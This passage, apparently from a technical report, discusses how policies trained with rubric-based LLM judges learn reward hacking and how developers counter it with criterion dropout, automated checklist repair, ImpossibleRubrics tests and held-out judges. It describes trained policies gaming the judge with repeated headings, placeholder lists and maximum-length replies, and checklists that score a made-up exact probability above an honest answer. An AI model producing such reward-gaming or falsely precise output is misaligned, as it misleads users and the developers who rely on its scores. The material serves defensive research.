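Suppose two replies each lead by 1 point in total, one through a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of ten. With half the criteria removed, both have an expected lead of 0.5, but the variance of that lead is 0.25 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Training therefore more reliably reinforces the reply that leads on ten criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

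They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the policies on separate benchmarks. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
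| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It requires no extra calls to the judge and, according to Yang and colleagues, only a one-line change to the reward function. On the medical task, removing 60% of the criteria made the score late in training slightly worse than with no dropout. Removing similarly worded criteria together worked better than removing them separately, because a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut.

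Without dropout, late replies in the study consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science reply ran to the length limit. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 on science without dropout and 0.347 with it.

Randomly dropping some of the judge's criteria during training isn't possible with a consistency score, which has only one criterion. A developer could instead check each reply against a random half of the persona, but a vague reply would pass whichever half the judge saw. Dropping criteria could help only if the reward also had criteria for answering the question, adding detail and varying the wording.

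### Repairing the checklist before training

Developers can look for gaps in the criteria before training starts and add new criteria to fill them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. One model writes a poor answer that earns full marks under the current checklist, a second confirms the flaw, and a third revises the checklist so that the answer no longer passes. A reviewer then checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times for each prompt.

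With the resulting checklists, GPT-4.1 mini picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The figure was 70.1% with checklists that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% with the best competing method. Policies trained on the repaired checklists did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. A successful repair takes at least six model calls, so seven rounds could take more than 40 calls per prompt, but developers need to do this only once.

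Of the remedies in this section, this one best fits the suspected problem with consistency scores. The attacking model would probably find Ruth's happy childhood in the first round, and the repair would add a criterion that she has to say where she grew up. But a conversation produces a new prompt at every turn, so a developer would need either a new checklist for each line or a general criterion, such as answering direct questions when the character would.

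A checklist can also demand more than the evidence supports. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write checklists for tasks in which the evidence doesn't support the conclusion the user asks for. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, although the documents include no prevention trials. Answering 0% earned full credit on the checklist. An answer written to exploit the checklist scored 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gives no such figure scored 36.

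Across 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of each model's checklists could be exploited in this way. The exact rate is uncertain, because changing only the setup of the model that checked the answers for honesty moved the rate for one set of 45 checklists from 33% to as much as 76%. The researchers didn't train policies on these checklists, but the incentive they found is the opposite of an incentive to evade. In a persona dialogue, a repair that goes too far could require a character to give an exact date they wouldn't remember.

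### Checking with other judges

Held-out judges don't change the reward, but developers can use them to decide when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o mini, the policy's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain, while the training judge's score kept rising.

The main drawback of better judges is their price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so they used it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models on 300 prompts per subject every 25 steps.

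They also tested a signal that needs no other judge. The policy writes replies with the checklist in its prompt, and software then compares the probability the policy assigns to those replies with and without the checklist. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the checklist describes. Across the four main runs, this signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. With a consistency reward, the signal would show whether the policy had learned to avoid contradictions, but not whether it had become vague.

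A held-out judge has the same limitation if it uses the same criterion. An evaluation of a persona model would therefore need judges from several developers and two sets of instructions. One set would ask about consistency. The other would ask which of two whole conversations was better, one from before training and one from after, without mentioning consistency. If judges preferred the trained model under the first set and the untrained model under the second, the model's developers would need to change the score and not just the judge.
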